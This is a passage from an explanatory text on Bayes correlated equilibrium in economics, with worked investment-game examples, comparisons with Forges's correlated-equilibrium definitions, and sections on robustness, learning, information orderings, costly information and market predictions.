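- After a bad report the chance of good demand is only 20%. Obedience to "invest" then requires 0.2 × 0.55 × *p*(G) − 0.8 × *p*(B) ≥ 0, where *p*(G) and *p*(B) are the probabilities that a firm with a bad report invests in each state. With *p*(G) at its maximum of 1, *p*(B) can be at most 13.75%.

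One bad market in five produces a good report, and the firm may invest in all of these. It invests in at most 13.75% of the other bad markets, so it invests in at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1375 = 31% of bad markets in total. Its overall probability of investing is therefore at most 65.5%, down from 77.5% when it has no report.

### What the analyst no longer has to know

The theorem requires the analyst to know less, but the players still know as much about their own situation as in any standard model. According to Koh, the basic game and the information structure are common knowledge to the players, while the analyst specifies only the minimum. Firm 1 still knows how accurate firm 2's research is, or knows the correct probability of each possible level of accuracy. The players also have a common prior, which Bergemann and Morris acknowledge is a restriction in an otherwise permissive approach.

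Still, this removes the difficulty that Lizzi and Joanna's emails created. Under the usual method, the analyst had to decide whether the state was common knowledge or merely known through a hundred confirmations, and the prediction depended on the answer. Both predictions are BCEs, because neither player gains by switching actions alone, whether both always choose A or both choose A in state one and B in state two. A table with eight entries covers both cases, along with every other communication system they might have used. But the analyst can no longer say which of the two predicted outcomes will happen.

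The information can also differ across markets. Suppose one firm in each of many markets decides whether to invest. Half of these firms know only the prior, and the other half know demand exactly. Firms then invest in half of the good markets and none of the bad ones. The average of two BCEs is a BCE, so by the theorem a single information structure could also have produced this pattern. For example, each firm could receive a report that, when demand is good, reveals this half the time and is otherwise blank. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses this property to analyse bids from many auctions, where the bidders' information and the equilibrium they play may differ from one auction to the next.

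The theorem assumes that everyone acts once and at the same time. When players move in turn, extra information may concern earlier moves as well as the state. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, give an example in which player 2 chooses after player 1 but doesn't see player 1's choice. If we treat the choices as simultaneous, the game has a single BCE, in which each player gets 1. But if player 2 found out what player 1 had done, there would be an equilibrium in which each got 2. Makris and Renou restore the equivalence by letting the mediator make a new recommendation at every stage, which can depend on what the players have done so far. Koh proves a similar result for firms that compete period after period, as long as the unobserved shocks in one period don't depend on earlier ones. The obedience conditions in Koh's setting are generally no longer linear,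 because what a firm gains by obeying today depends on the recommendations it expects in future.

### Why the mediator doesn't have to exist

The all-knowing mediator compactly represents every way that firms' private information can depend on the state of demand. Private information normally does depend on the state. A customer survey, for example, tends to give better results in a good market than in a bad one, even though nobody involved knows which kind of market it is. Bergemann and Morris admit that a mediator who knows the state when no firm does "seems contrived" as a starting point for defining an equilibrium, but the theorem is about private information and makes no claim about mediators.

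Bergemann and Morris compare this with a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who worked out the best possible rules for trade between a buyer and a seller. Few real negotiations have anyone who could impose such rules, but the result gives an upper limit on what any form of bargaining can achieve.

A real designer, such as the official who publishes market statistics, first commits to a rule for generating signals. Then the state is settled, and the players receive their signals and act. The designer doesn't need to know the state. For example, a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what is wrong with the patient, and a prosecutor can choose how to investigate without ever learning whether the defendant is guilty.

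Commitment matters, however, when someone chooses the information to influence the firm. Suppose an official wants the firm to invest and has promised to write "invest" in only 55% of bad markets. Once the official learns that demand is bad, writing "invest" is always more tempting. A firm that expected the official to give in would learn nothing from the report and would stay out. An analyst who only wants bounds can ignore this problem, because nobody is making promises.

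When there is only one player, who has no information beyond the prior, the real designer's problem is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow made popular in 2011. The designer is the sender and the player is the receiver. The one-firm investment problem is their leading example with different labels.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve this problem through the receiver's beliefs. The firm invests if it thinks the chance of good demand is at least 1/1.55, or 64.5%. Without a report, its belief is 50%. A report can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages 50%. The sender wants the belief to reach 64.5% as often as possible, so it should be zero the rest of the time. If it reaches 64.5% with probability *s*, then *s* × 0.645 = 0.5, which gives *s* = 0.775, the same answer as the linear program. On a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, this amounts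 to drawing the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below the payoff, so economists call the method concavification. It becomes much harder with several players, because the sender has to keep track of their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

A real designer also faces a problem if the players have information that the designer can't see. In the example where the firm has its own 80% accurate report, the official can reach the 65.5% maximum only by giving advice that depends on what that report was. If the official has to ask, a firm with a good report will lie. It would expect to earn about 0.41 by claiming its report was bad and getting the more selective advice meant for firms with bad reports, but only 0.24 by telling the truth, since it would then always hear "invest". So an official who has to rely on the firm's word can't get it to invest 65.5% of the time. For the analyst, 65.5%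 is still the correct upper bound, because the firm's other sources of information might happen to be related to its own report in this way without anyone having asked.

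## How does it differ from earlier forms of correlated equilibrium?

In Chicken, the payoffs were known and neither player had a private signal, so the mediator had nothing to find out. When players do have signals, a definition of correlated equilibrium must specify whether the mediator's recommendations can depend on the payoff state, the players' signals, only what the players choose to report, or none of these. This choice matters even when there is only one player.

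In a BCE, the firm with its own 80% accurate report can invest up to 65.5% of the time, because its recommendation may depend on both demand and the report. If the mediator can use demand but has to ask the firm what its report said, the maximum falls to 59%. The mediator reaches this maximum by always recommending investment to a firm that claims a good report, and by recommending it to a firm that claims a bad report in 58% of good markets and 8% of bad ones. A firm with a good report then expects a payoff of 0.24 whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to lie. If the mediator can't use demand either, it can't tell the firm anything new, and the firm invests only when its own report is good, which is 50% of the time.

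The older literature on correlated equilibrium deals with mediators of this last kind, who have no information of their own and can only pass the players' information around.

### Forges's definitions

*Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete informations* (Forges, 1993) compared the versions then in use and showed that they are not equivalent. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges, 2006) re-examined some of them because of a mistake in the 1993 paper. The table follows Bergemann and Morris's restatement of the five definitions and adds BCE.

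| Version | What recommendations may depend on | Do players report their signals? | What players must be willing to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | Chance alone | No | Follow a plan with an action for every signal, after reading all of it |
| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | Chance alone | No | Follow such a plan, after seeing only the action for their actual signal |
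| Communication equilibrium | Reported signals | Yes | Report truthfully and obey |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | True signals, if no recommendation tells a player anything about the others' signals | No, the mediator knows them | Obey |
| Bayesian solution | True signals | No, the mediator knows them | Obey |
| BCE | True signals and the payoff state | No, the mediator knows them | Obey |

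A mediator who can only randomise, without knowing the players' signals, can still give each player a plan that depends on that player's own signal, such as "invest if your report is good, otherwise stay out". But one player's plan can't respond to another player's signal. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) gives an example. Two players each receive signal 1 or signal 2, independently and with equal probability. They are to choose the same action unless both have signal 2, when they are to choose different actions. Their plans fix four actions, one for each player after each signal. If the players' actions match in all three cases where they should, all four actions must be the same, so they also match when both players have signal 2. A mediator who doesn't know the signals therefore succeeds at most 75% of the time, while one who knows them can always succeed.

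If both players earn 1 from success and 0 from failure, they have no reason to lie about their signals, so a communication equilibrium also achieves 100%. *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) describes a similar game for three players, in which the highest success rate with plans is again 75%. But the players can succeed every time by measuring three entangled particles, without learning anything about each other's signals.

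Players often do have a reason to lie, and communication equilibrium has to rule out lying and disobeying in combination. Write *p*(*t*, *θ*) for the probability of signals *t* and state *θ*, and *ρ*(*a* | *t*) for the probability that the mediator recommends the actions *a* after hearing reports *t*. For a player with signal *tᵢ*, every false report *tᵢ′* and every rule *δ* for replacing recommended actions with others, the requirement is

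Σ *p*(*t*, *θ*) × *ρ*(*a* | *tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*) × *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) ≥ Σ *p*(*t*, *θ*) × *ρ*(*a* | *tᵢ′*, *t₋ᵢ*) × *uᵢ*(*δ*(*aᵢ*), *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*),

where both sums run over actions, states and the other players' signals.

The firm example shows why the combination matters if, like Bergemann and Morris, we also let the firm make a small investment. Suppose this gains 0.4 in a good market and loses 0.5 in a bad one. Under the 59% scheme, a firm with a good report expects 0.24 if it tells the truth and obeys. It expects no more than that if it lies and then obeys, and only 0.22 if it tells the truth and then makes the small investment. But it expects 0.28 if it claims a bad report, invests when told to, and makes the small investment when told to stay out.

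Seeing the whole plan, as a player does in the strategic form but not in the agent normal form, can also tell the player enough to make it disobey. Suppose the mediator gives the firm a plan without asking about its report. If the plan is "invest only if your report is good", the firm can infer that the outlook is worse than if the plan were "invest either way". It would then prefer the small investment even with a good report. In the agent normal form, a firm with a good report would see only "invest" under either plan, and would obey.

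Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is also an agent normal form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium, and all three kinds are Bayesian solutions. Agent normal form correlated equilibrium and communication equilibrium each allow some outcomes that the other excludes. Forges proved that agent normal form correlated equilibrium is the version that extends Aumann's 1987 theorem to players whose signals are fixed by the model.

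### An outcome that only BCE allows

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) begins with a game in which two players each choose A or B and know only that two payoff states are equally likely.

| | Same action | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| State one | 1 each | 0 each |
| State two | 0 each | 1 each |

The players have no signals, so under all five of Forges's definitions the recommendations can't depend on the state. Any pair of actions pays each player 1/2 on average, so each expects exactly 1/2. In a BCE, the recommendations can depend on the state. The mediator tosses a coin to choose between "both A" and "both B" in state one, and to decide who plays A and who plays B in state two. Both players always earn 1, the most they could get, so they obey.

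If the analyst's list of signals is complete, one can soundly object that this mediator uses a fact nobody in the game knows. The two players couldn't work out the state even by pooling everything they have been told, so it is hard to see how their behaviour could depend on it. For example, an arbitrator who knows only what the parties say can achieve only communication equilibria.

An analyst uses BCE when the model may omit some of what the players know. Suppose each player has seen a reading, A or B, on their own instrument. The readings agree in state one and differ in state two, and each is equally likely to be A or B in either state, so neither player learns anything about the state from their own reading. If each plays the letter they saw, both always earn 1 without a mediator. An analyst who had ruled out recommendations that depend on the state would have predicted 1/2. Allowing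 such recommendations lets the set of BCEs account for all the additional information that players might have. Forges reached a related conclusion in 1993, that the earlier definitions become equivalent once the model no longer fixes the players' signals.

### Recommendations that leave beliefs unchanged

In this game, a player who hears "A" from the mediator still thinks the two states are equally likely, and still knows that the other player thinks so too. A BCE is belief-invariant if this holds for every player, meaning that the chance of hearing a given recommendation depends only on the player's own signal, not on the state or anyone else's signal.

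This restriction can rule out most of the outcomes that BCE allows. If the two firms know only the prior and investing together brings an extra payoff of 0.1, a BCE can produce up to 1.72 investors on average. In the only belief-invariant BCE, neither firm invests, because a firm that still thinks good and bad demand equally likely expects to lose by investing, whatever its rival does.

Forges in 2006, and Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya in 2010, studied belief-invariant solutions with the further restriction that recommendations can't depend on the state. The version without that restriction matters because a player's belief hierarchy, the chain of beliefs about the state and about others' beliefs, doesn't fully describe the player's information. In the instrument example, readings A and B give a player identical hierarchies, which economists call duplicated hierarchies. Treating the two readings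 as the same signal would destroy the correlation that doubles the players' payoffs, even though it seems natural to merge them.

Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proved that every information structure splits into a part without duplicates and a correlating device from which no player learns anything on their own. The belief-invariant BCEs of the part without duplicates are therefore the outcomes that Bayes Nash equilibrium can produce across all models with the same hierarchies. These equilibria suit an analyst who knows what the players believe about the state and about each other's beliefs, but not how their signals are correlated beyond that.

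### Which predictions survive small mistakes?

Morris and Ui ask what such an analyst can predict if the hierarchies are also slightly wrong. They add to their game a third state with a tiny probability, in which player 1 is sure to choose A and player 2 wants to choose differently. The state depends on a random whole number, with 0 giving the new state, odd numbers giving state one, and the other even numbers giving state two. Player 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, and player 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. When a player can't tell which of two numbers was drawn, the lower is slightly more likely.

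Player 2 chooses B on learning that the number is 0 or 1, to differ from player 1. Player 1 therefore chooses B on learning that it is 1 or 2, to match player 2. Player 2 then chooses A on learning that it is 2 or 3, to differ from player 1, and so on for higher numbers. In the only equilibrium, the players choose the right combination for every number from 1 up. They almost always think states one and two are about equally likely, as in the original game, but they earn about 1 instead of 1/2. A remote doubt makes the players coordinate here, whereas it stopped them from coordinating in Rubinstein's email game.

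No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original game comes close to this outcome, but the belief-invariant BCE in which both players always earn 1 does. Morris and Ui call a belief-invariant BCE robust if every model sufficiently near the analyst's has a belief-invariant BCE close to the original equilibrium. In a nearby model, the players have the original payoffs with probability close to one and nearly the original belief hierarchies, but there can be any amount of duplication and correlation.

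Their condition for robustness uses a potential, a single function of the actions and the state. Whenever one player changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If only one belief-invariant BCE maximises the potential's expected value, that BCE is robust. In the A and B game, the players' common payoff is a potential.

Many games have no potential, so Morris and Ui prove their main theorem for a generalized potential, which assigns values to sets of actions. For any belief a player holds about the others and the state, the set with the highest expected value must contain a best response. The theorem is that the belief-invariant BCEs in which players choose from the value-maximising sets are robust as a group. Every game has a trivial generalized potential, which puts all of a player's actions in one set, but then the group contains every belief-invariant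 BCE.

The prediction is more familiar in supermodular games, where higher actions by others make a higher action more attractive. If such a game has a potential and only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises it, that equilibrium is robust. Suppose the two firms know only the prior and gain an extra 0.3, instead of 0.1, from investing together. Both investing and neither investing are now equilibria. The expected potential is 0 if neither invests, −0.225 if one does and −0.45 + 0.3 = −0.15 if both do, so the robust prediction is no investment. If the extra gain were above 0.45, the robust prediction would be that both invest. In the A and B game, which is not supermodular, no Bayes Nash equilibrium is robust.

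The condition is sufficient, but Morris and Ui leave open whether something like it is also necessary, even in supermodular games with two actions.

### Where do players who learn end up?

Players might also reach a correlated equilibrium by trial and error. A player's swap regret is the amount they would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they had used it. In games without private information, if every player's average swap regret falls towards zero, the record of their past play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

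Fujii extends this to games in which players receive new signals every round. Each player now also asks whether, after receiving one signal, they would have done better to act as they would have after another. Fujii calls the resulting measure untruthful swap regret, and it covers the same combinations of lying and disobeying that communication equilibrium rules out. If every player keeps this regret low, play approaches a communication equilibrium that a mediator using only chance could also have produced. In the game with signals 1 and 2, such players would succeed at most 75% of the time on average, because in each round they act separately on their own signals.

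Learning of this kind can be fast. *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) gives a method that reaches an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of signals. Computer scientists sometimes call these narrower versions BCE, so a proof that learning leads to "BCE" may not be about Bergemann and Morris's set.

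Fujii's learners end up inside the set of BCEs because every communication equilibrium is also a BCE. The BCE bounds therefore apply to their average behaviour even if they never settle into a Bayes Nash equilibrium. Simpler learning rules may guarantee only a coarse equilibrium, a weaker kind in which players commit to obeying their recommendations before hearing them. A coarse equilibrium can lie outside the BCE bounds. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) defines a "semicoarse" equilibrium to describe more precisely where bidders end up if they keep adjusting their bids in whichever direction raises their payoff.

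## How do assumptions about information narrow the predictions?

If we know nothing about the firm's information beyond the prior, we can say only that it invests between 0% and 77.5% of the time. Analysts often know something that would narrow this range, for example that every firm in the industry buys the same trade survey, or that each can at least see its own orders. Adding minimum information can only shrink the set of BCEs, but how much depends on both the game and the information.

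### One firm with its own report

Suppose the single firm that gains 0.55 by investing in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one receives a report that is right with probability *q*. Without the report, obedience to "invest" required one inequality to hold. With the report, it requires two, one after a good report and one after a bad report, and these add up to the original. Any outcome that satisfies both therefore satisfies the original inequality, but an outcome that satisfies the original may not satisfy both.

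For example, suppose the firm invests in every good market and in 55% of bad ones. It breaks even overall, so the sum is zero. If the firm has an 80% accurate report, the cases with a good report contribute at least ½ × (0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2) = 0.12 to the sum, so the cases with a bad report must contribute −0.12 or less. A firm with a bad report would therefore refuse to invest when told to. Without the report, the firm couldn't tell these cases apart, and the gains in some would offset the losses in others.

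The report also sets a minimum on investment in good markets. Write *x* for the gain in a good market, and let *s*(G) and *s*(B) be the probabilities that a firm with a good report stays out when demand is good and when it is bad. It obeys "stay out" only if investing would not pay:

*q* × *s*(G) × *x* − (1 − *q*) × *s*(B) ≤ 0.

Since *s*(B) can't exceed 1, *s*(G) is at most (1 − *q*)/(*qx*). A fraction *q* of good markets produce a good report, so firms with good reports stay out of at most (1 − *q*)/*x* of all good markets. They therefore invest in at least *q* − (1 − *q*)/*x* of them, the bound that Bergemann and Morris give. Firms with bad reports need not invest at all.

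The maximum for bad markets is (1 − *q*)(1 + *x*), where *x* = 0.55. The same reasoning gave 31% for an 80% accurate report.

| Accuracy of the report | Least investment in good markets | Most investment in bad markets | Overall probability of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 55% | 0% to 77.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 55% | 0% to 77.5% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 46.5% | 7.7% to 73.3% |
| 80% | 43.6% | 31% | 21.8% to 65.5% |
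| 90% | 71.8% | 15.5% | 35.9% to 57.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A firm with an 80% accurate report can stay out of more than half of all good markets if it also has a second source that sometimes proves demand is good and otherwise gives no signal. The absence of a signal is then mild evidence that demand is bad. After a good report, it can lower the firm's confidence that demand is good from 80% to 64.5%, where investing only breaks even and the firm is willing to stay out.

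### Why a weak report changes nothing

The 60% accurate report has no effect on the bounds. Even after a good report, the firm expects 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 = −0.07 from investing, so with no other information it never invests. Other information can offset the report completely. A mediator can still get the firm to invest in every good market and 55% of bad ones by saying "invest" in every good market, in 82.5% of the bad markets where the report is good, and in 36.7% of those where it is bad. The firm breaks even after either report, and the average over bad markets is still 55%.

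The report starts to matter once it is accurate enough for the firm to act on it alone, which requires *q* above 1/(1 + *x*), or 64.5%. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a good market paid 0.8 instead of 0.55, the threshold would be 55.6%, and a firm with the 60% accurate report would have to invest in at least 10% of good markets. So we can't tell how informative a report is from its effect in a single game.

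### Comparing reports for one decision maker

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare reports in general. He called a report an experiment, meaning a list of possible signals with the probability of each in every state. One experiment is sufficient for a second if adding noise to the first one's signals reproduces the second. For example, a firm with an 80% accurate report can turn it into a 70% accurate one by rolling a die and reversing the report if it rolls a six. The new report is correct with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7.

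Blackwell proved that one experiment is sufficient for another exactly when, in every decision problem, it lets a decision maker achieve at least as many combinations of actions and states or, equivalently, gives at least as high an expected payoff. Bergemann and Morris add another equivalent condition, that the set of BCEs is no larger in any decision problem. A more informative experiment therefore lets the decision maker do more using only that experiment, while leaving the analyst with fewer possible outcomes.

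Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. Compare the 80% accurate report with one that is favourable in every good market and in 55% of bad ones:

- If investing gains 0.3 or loses 1, the firm needs to be 77% sure of good demand. It can use the 80% report, but the other report never makes it more than 64.5% sure, so it never invests.
- If investing gains 10 or loses 1, the firm invests after either result of the 80% report, so that report is useless to it. The other report sometimes proves that demand is bad, which saves the firm from a loss.

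### Comparing information for several players

With several players, we also have to consider what each player's signal reveals about the others' signals. Bergemann and Morris therefore introduced a many-player version of Blackwell's order, called individual sufficiency. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) uses it to test what airlines know, and sets out the definition in two steps.

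Take two information structures, *S* with signals *t* and *S′* with signals *t′*. A combined information structure gives every player *i* both signals, *tᵢ* and *tᵢ′*. The joint probabilities of the *t* signals in each state must be those of *S*, and the joint probabilities of the *t′* signals must be those of *S′*, but the two sets of signals can be correlated in any way. *S* is individually sufficient for *S′* if some combined structure satisfies, for every player,

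Pr(*tᵢ′* | *tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*, *θ*) = Pr(*tᵢ′* | *tᵢ*).

In words, a player who has seen *tᵢ* learns nothing more about the state or about the others' signals in *S* by also seeing *tᵢ′*. With one player, this is Blackwell's condition.

The condition applies to each player separately. The two instruments described earlier reveal the state only when their readings are combined, and either reading alone is uninformative. Having no information is therefore individually sufficient for having the instruments. If instead firm 1 knows demand and firm 2 knows nothing, pooling their information would reveal everything. Yet this structure is not individually sufficient for the one in which firm 2 knows demand and firm 1 knows nothing, because firm 2 knows less in the first structure than in the second.

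The order also leaves many structures unranked. For example, it doesn't rank two firms with separate 80% accurate reports against two firms with one shared 80% accurate report. Adding any noise to an 80% accurate report makes it less accurate, so for either structure to rank above the other, the reports in one would have to be exact copies of those in the other. This is impossible because the shared reports always agree and the separate ones sometimes don't.

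Bergemann and Morris proved that *S* is individually sufficient for *S′* if and only if, in every basic game, each outcome that is a BCE with *S* as minimum information is also a BCE with *S′* as minimum information.

Sufficiency implies a smaller set because any BCE under *S* can be converted into a BCE under *S′* without changing which actions occur in which states. Starting from a BCE under *S*, we can use the combined structure to give each player a signal *tᵢ′* as well. A player who knows their recommendation and *tᵢ* learns nothing more from *tᵢ′*, so they remain willing to obey. They also remain willing after *tᵢ* is taken away, because the recommended action was best for every value of *tᵢ* that could have come with this recommendation and this *tᵢ′*, and is therefore best on average.

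For the converse, we need a game in which a smaller set of BCEs implies the condition. Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024) construct one, called a separation game, in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*. Each player either announces a signal from *S* or takes one of several "spoiler" actions. The spoilers are like small side bets attached to each announcement, at odds that are fair only to someone with exactly the beliefs that go with the announced signal. Anyone with different beliefs prefers one of the bets.

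When the players have the signals in *S*, announcing them truthfully is a BCE. If the set of BCEs under *S* is contained in the set under *S′*, the same outcome must be a BCE under *S′*. In that BCE, a player sees *tᵢ′* and receives a recommendation to announce *tᵢ*. The player obeys only if their beliefs about the state and the other announcements are exactly those that go with *tᵢ*, so *tᵢ′* adds no information to *tᵢ*. The signals and recommendations therefore form the kind of combined structure that individual sufficiency requires.

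### Why knowing more can make players worse off

A single decision maker can always ignore extra information, so having it never hurts. Economists have long known that it can hurt players in games, and a 1971 article by Jack Hirshleifer is a standard reference. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, with equal odds for each. If both agree to pool their harvests, each gets a payoff of 0.6. If either refuses, the farmer whose field stays dry gets 1 and the other gets 0. Without a forecast, refusing gives each an expected payoff of only 0.5, so there is an equilibrium in which they pool. If a public forecast reveals which field will flood, the farmer whose field will stay dry refuses, so each farmer's expected payoff before the forecast falls to 0.5.

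The set of BCEs also shrinks. If the analyst assumes only that the farmers know the odds, they might pool with any frequency from never to always. If the analyst knows that they have seen the forecast, the only prediction is that they never pool.

Bergemann and Morris explain this with two effects of information. Players with more information can match their actions to the state more closely, which makes more outcomes possible. They also have more opportunities to gain by deviating, which makes fewer outcomes possible. Both effects operate in ordinary equilibrium, so extra information can add outcomes or remove them. The set of BCEs already allows for players having any extra information, so the first effect is absent. Assuming that players do have some of that information only rules out outcomes that depended on their not having it.

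An analyst who compares ordinary equilibria must therefore use a different ordering of information structures. According to Brooks and colleagues, Olivier Gossner identified in 2000 the conditions under which one structure allows every Bayes Nash equilibrium outcome of another, whatever the game. The players must be able to reproduce the other structure's signals by each adding noise to their own, and no player may learn anything useful by looking back at their original signal. The farmers could try to reproduce the case without a forecast by ignoring it, but the lucky one would gain by looking. By contrast, two players with the instruments can safely ignore their readings, because each reading is useless if the other is ignored.

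### Limits on what players can know

Assuming that players have some minimum information rules out predictions that rely on them knowing less, but a BCE may still require them to know implausibly much. Brooks and colleagues instead study an upper limit on information. Under suitable limits, the analyst keeps the obedience conditions unchanged and adds a restriction on the table of outcomes itself. A limit is suitable if, whenever it allows some information, it also allows whatever would remain after each player separately added noise to their own signal.

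One of their measures is the total variation distance between the actual table and the table that would result if actions had the same overall frequencies but were independent of the state. For the single firm with two equally likely states, the sum of the absolute differences between the two tables equals the gap between its probabilities of investing in good and bad markets. Suppose this gap is at most 0.3, so *p*(G) − *p*(B) ≤ 0.3. Obedience still requires *p*(B) ≤ 0.55 × *p*(G). Together these give *p*(G) ≤ 0.3/0.45, or 66.7%, with *p*(B) at most 36.7%. The firm's overall probability of investing is then at most 51.7%, instead of 77.5%. A firm with poor information is hard to persuade to invest, because it will follow a recommendation to invest only if it is told to stay out often enough in bad markets.

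### When players pay for information

So far, players have not chosen their information. In practice, firms commission research, and they don't pay for research they won't use. Models of rational inattention capture this by letting players choose what to learn, at a cost. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, ask which outcomes can arise in such models without assuming a particular cost function. They require only that learning nothing is free, that more informative signals in Blackwell's sense cost strictly more, and that a player who can get some information can also get any less informative version of it.

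When players choose what costly information to acquire, the possible outcomes are the BCEs that also satisfy a separation condition. This condition requires that if two recommendations give a player different beliefs about the state and the others' actions, no single action is a best response to both. Otherwise the player could take that action in both cases and save the cost of telling them apart.

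The outcome in which the single firm invests 77.5% of the time fails this test. The firm only breaks even when it follows a recommendation to invest, so staying out is a best response to both recommendations. The report therefore earns the firm nothing, and the firm wouldn't pay for it. But if the report says "invest" in 54% of bad markets instead of 55%, following it gains the firm 0.005 on average. The firm would buy this report at any price below that and then invest 77% of the time. So the separation condition removes the extreme outcome but leaves others as close to it as we like.

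In some games the condition removes much more. In Denti and Ravid's example, Ann and Bob each choose between funding project A, funding project B and leaving their money in the market. If both fund the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it is the worse. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose that half the time they both fund the better project, and half the time they both stay in the market. This is a BCE, because neither can gain by changing their choice alone. But when Ann is recommended the market, she gets 0 whatever she does, so she could fund A in that case as well as when she is recommended A, and lose nothing. She therefore has no reason to acquire information that distinguishes the two recommendations, and the outcome fails the separation condition. If either player ever chooses the market in a separated BCE, both always choose it.

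This example depends on an exact tie. If the market's payoff were slightly below 0, choosing it would never be a best response, and these outcomes would not be BCEs. Denti and Ravid show that such ties are the exception. For almost all payoffs, meaning with probability one if payoffs are drawn at random, separated BCEs come arbitrarily close to every BCE. In those games, an analyst who bounds an expected quantity such as total investment gets the same bounds whether or not acquiring information reduces players' payoffs.

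However, many of the games that economists care about are exceptions. For example, a losing bidder in an auction usually gets the same payoff whatever they bid, so the rules themselves create ties between payoffs. Denti and Ravid name auctions and oligopolies as important cases that their result for typical games doesn't cover. They also show that separated BCEs either come arbitrarily close to every BCE or are as sparse in the set of BCEs as a line in a square.

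The same behaviour can leave players with different payoffs when information is costly, because they may have spent their gains on acquiring it. If Ann and Bob's market option pays slightly less than 0, the lowest average payoff each can get with free information is 0.6. With costly information, they might always coordinate on the worse project, which earns each of them 1 before paying for information. A player who knew nothing and always funded A would match the other only half the time and earn 0.5, so the information could cost each player as much as 0.5, leaving each with 0.5.

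This difference can change what a cautious government should do. Denti and Ravid consider investors who may attack a weak bank at a cost of *k* each. If enough of them attack, the bank fails, and each attacker gains 1 before costs while each investor who held back loses *x*. Provided that no single investor can decide the result against all the others, the worst average payoff with costly information is −*xk*/(1 + *x*). If *k* is 0.5 and *x* is 1, that is a loss of 0.25 per investor. This payoff doesn't depend on how many attackers the bank can withstand, so a government that judges policies by their worst case would spend nothing on strengthening the bank if it thought investors paid for their information, but might do so if it thought they already had it.

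## What can be predicted about markets and economies when information is unknown?

In the investment game, the expected number of firms investing could be anything from 0 to 1.72. But when firms choose how much to produce, an analyst can sometimes predict average output exactly without knowing anything about what information the firms have.

### Producers facing uncertain demand

Take a market with a very large number of small producers. The price is *θ* − 4*A*, where *A* is average output and *θ* is the uncertain level of demand. Demand has a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Producing *a* units costs a firm ½*a*², so one more unit costs it about *a*. It does best to produce until this equals the price it expects:

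*a* = E[*θ*] − 4E[*A*],

where E is the firm's expectation given whatever it knows. Bergemann and Morris analyse every game whose best responses have the form

*a* = *r*E[*A*] + *s*E[*θ*] + *k*.

In the example, *r* = −4, *s* = 1 and *k* = 0. A negative *r* means players want to do less when others do more. It is positive for, say, forecasters who want to stay close to the average forecast. Bergemann and Morris assume *r* is below 1, which guarantees a single equilibrium when everyone knows demand.

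To find mean output, average both sides of the equation over everything that might happen. Information can make a firm more or less optimistic about demand, but over all possible signals its expectation must average out to the prior mean *μ*. In the same way, its expectation of *A* must average out to the mean of *A*. If mean output is *m*, then *m* = *rm* + *sμ* + *k*, so

*m* = (*sμ* + *k*)/(1 − *r*).

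In the example this is 10/5 = 2, whatever the firms know. The prediction is exact because firms' output changes linearly with their expectations, so the extra output from optimistic firms cancels the shortfall from pessimistic ones. In the investment game, by contrast, a slight change in beliefs could make a firm invest instead of staying out.

Information does affect how much output varies. Write *c* for the correlation between any two firms' outputs and *d* for the correlation between a firm's output and demand. Suppose a mediator tells a firm to produce one unit more than usual. The firm obeys only if the recommendation itself changes its expectations by enough to justify exactly one more unit. With normal distributions, a recommendation one unit higher raises the firm's expectation of *θ* by *d* × SD(*θ*)/SD(*a*), where SD is the standard deviation, and raises its expectation of *A* by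 *c*. Obedience therefore requires

*s* × *d* × SD(*θ*)/SD(*a*) + *r* × *c* = 1, or SD(*a*) = *s* × *d* × SD(*θ*)/(1 − *rc*).

The correlations face only two limits. The sign of *d* must match the sign of *s*, and *d*² can't exceed *c*. The second limit arises because firms that all follow demand closely must also follow each other. Any pair of correlations within these limits belongs to some BCE. Bergemann and Morris also show that any such pair can arise when each firm sees just one private report and one public report, both equal to demand plus normally distributed noise.

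For the example, this gives:

| What the firms know | *d* | *c* | SD of one firm's output | SD of average output | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | – | – | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| One public report, noise variance 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.005 |
| Separate private reports, noise variance 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.031 |
| Demand itself | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.020 |

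The public and private reports are equally accurate, but firms respond more strongly to the private ones. A firm raises its output by 0.125 for each unit by which a private report exceeds the report's average. If the same good news is public, the firm knows that the other firms will also expand and push the price down, so it raises output by only 0.05 per unit.

An analyst who knows the payoffs and the prior can predict mean output exactly, but can only bound the standard deviation of a firm's output between 0 and 0.25. The correlations could take almost any value, and observing them does not help to estimate *r*. Assuming that every firm has at least the private report in the table narrows the predictions a little, because the correlation between a firm's output and demand must then be at least 0.5.

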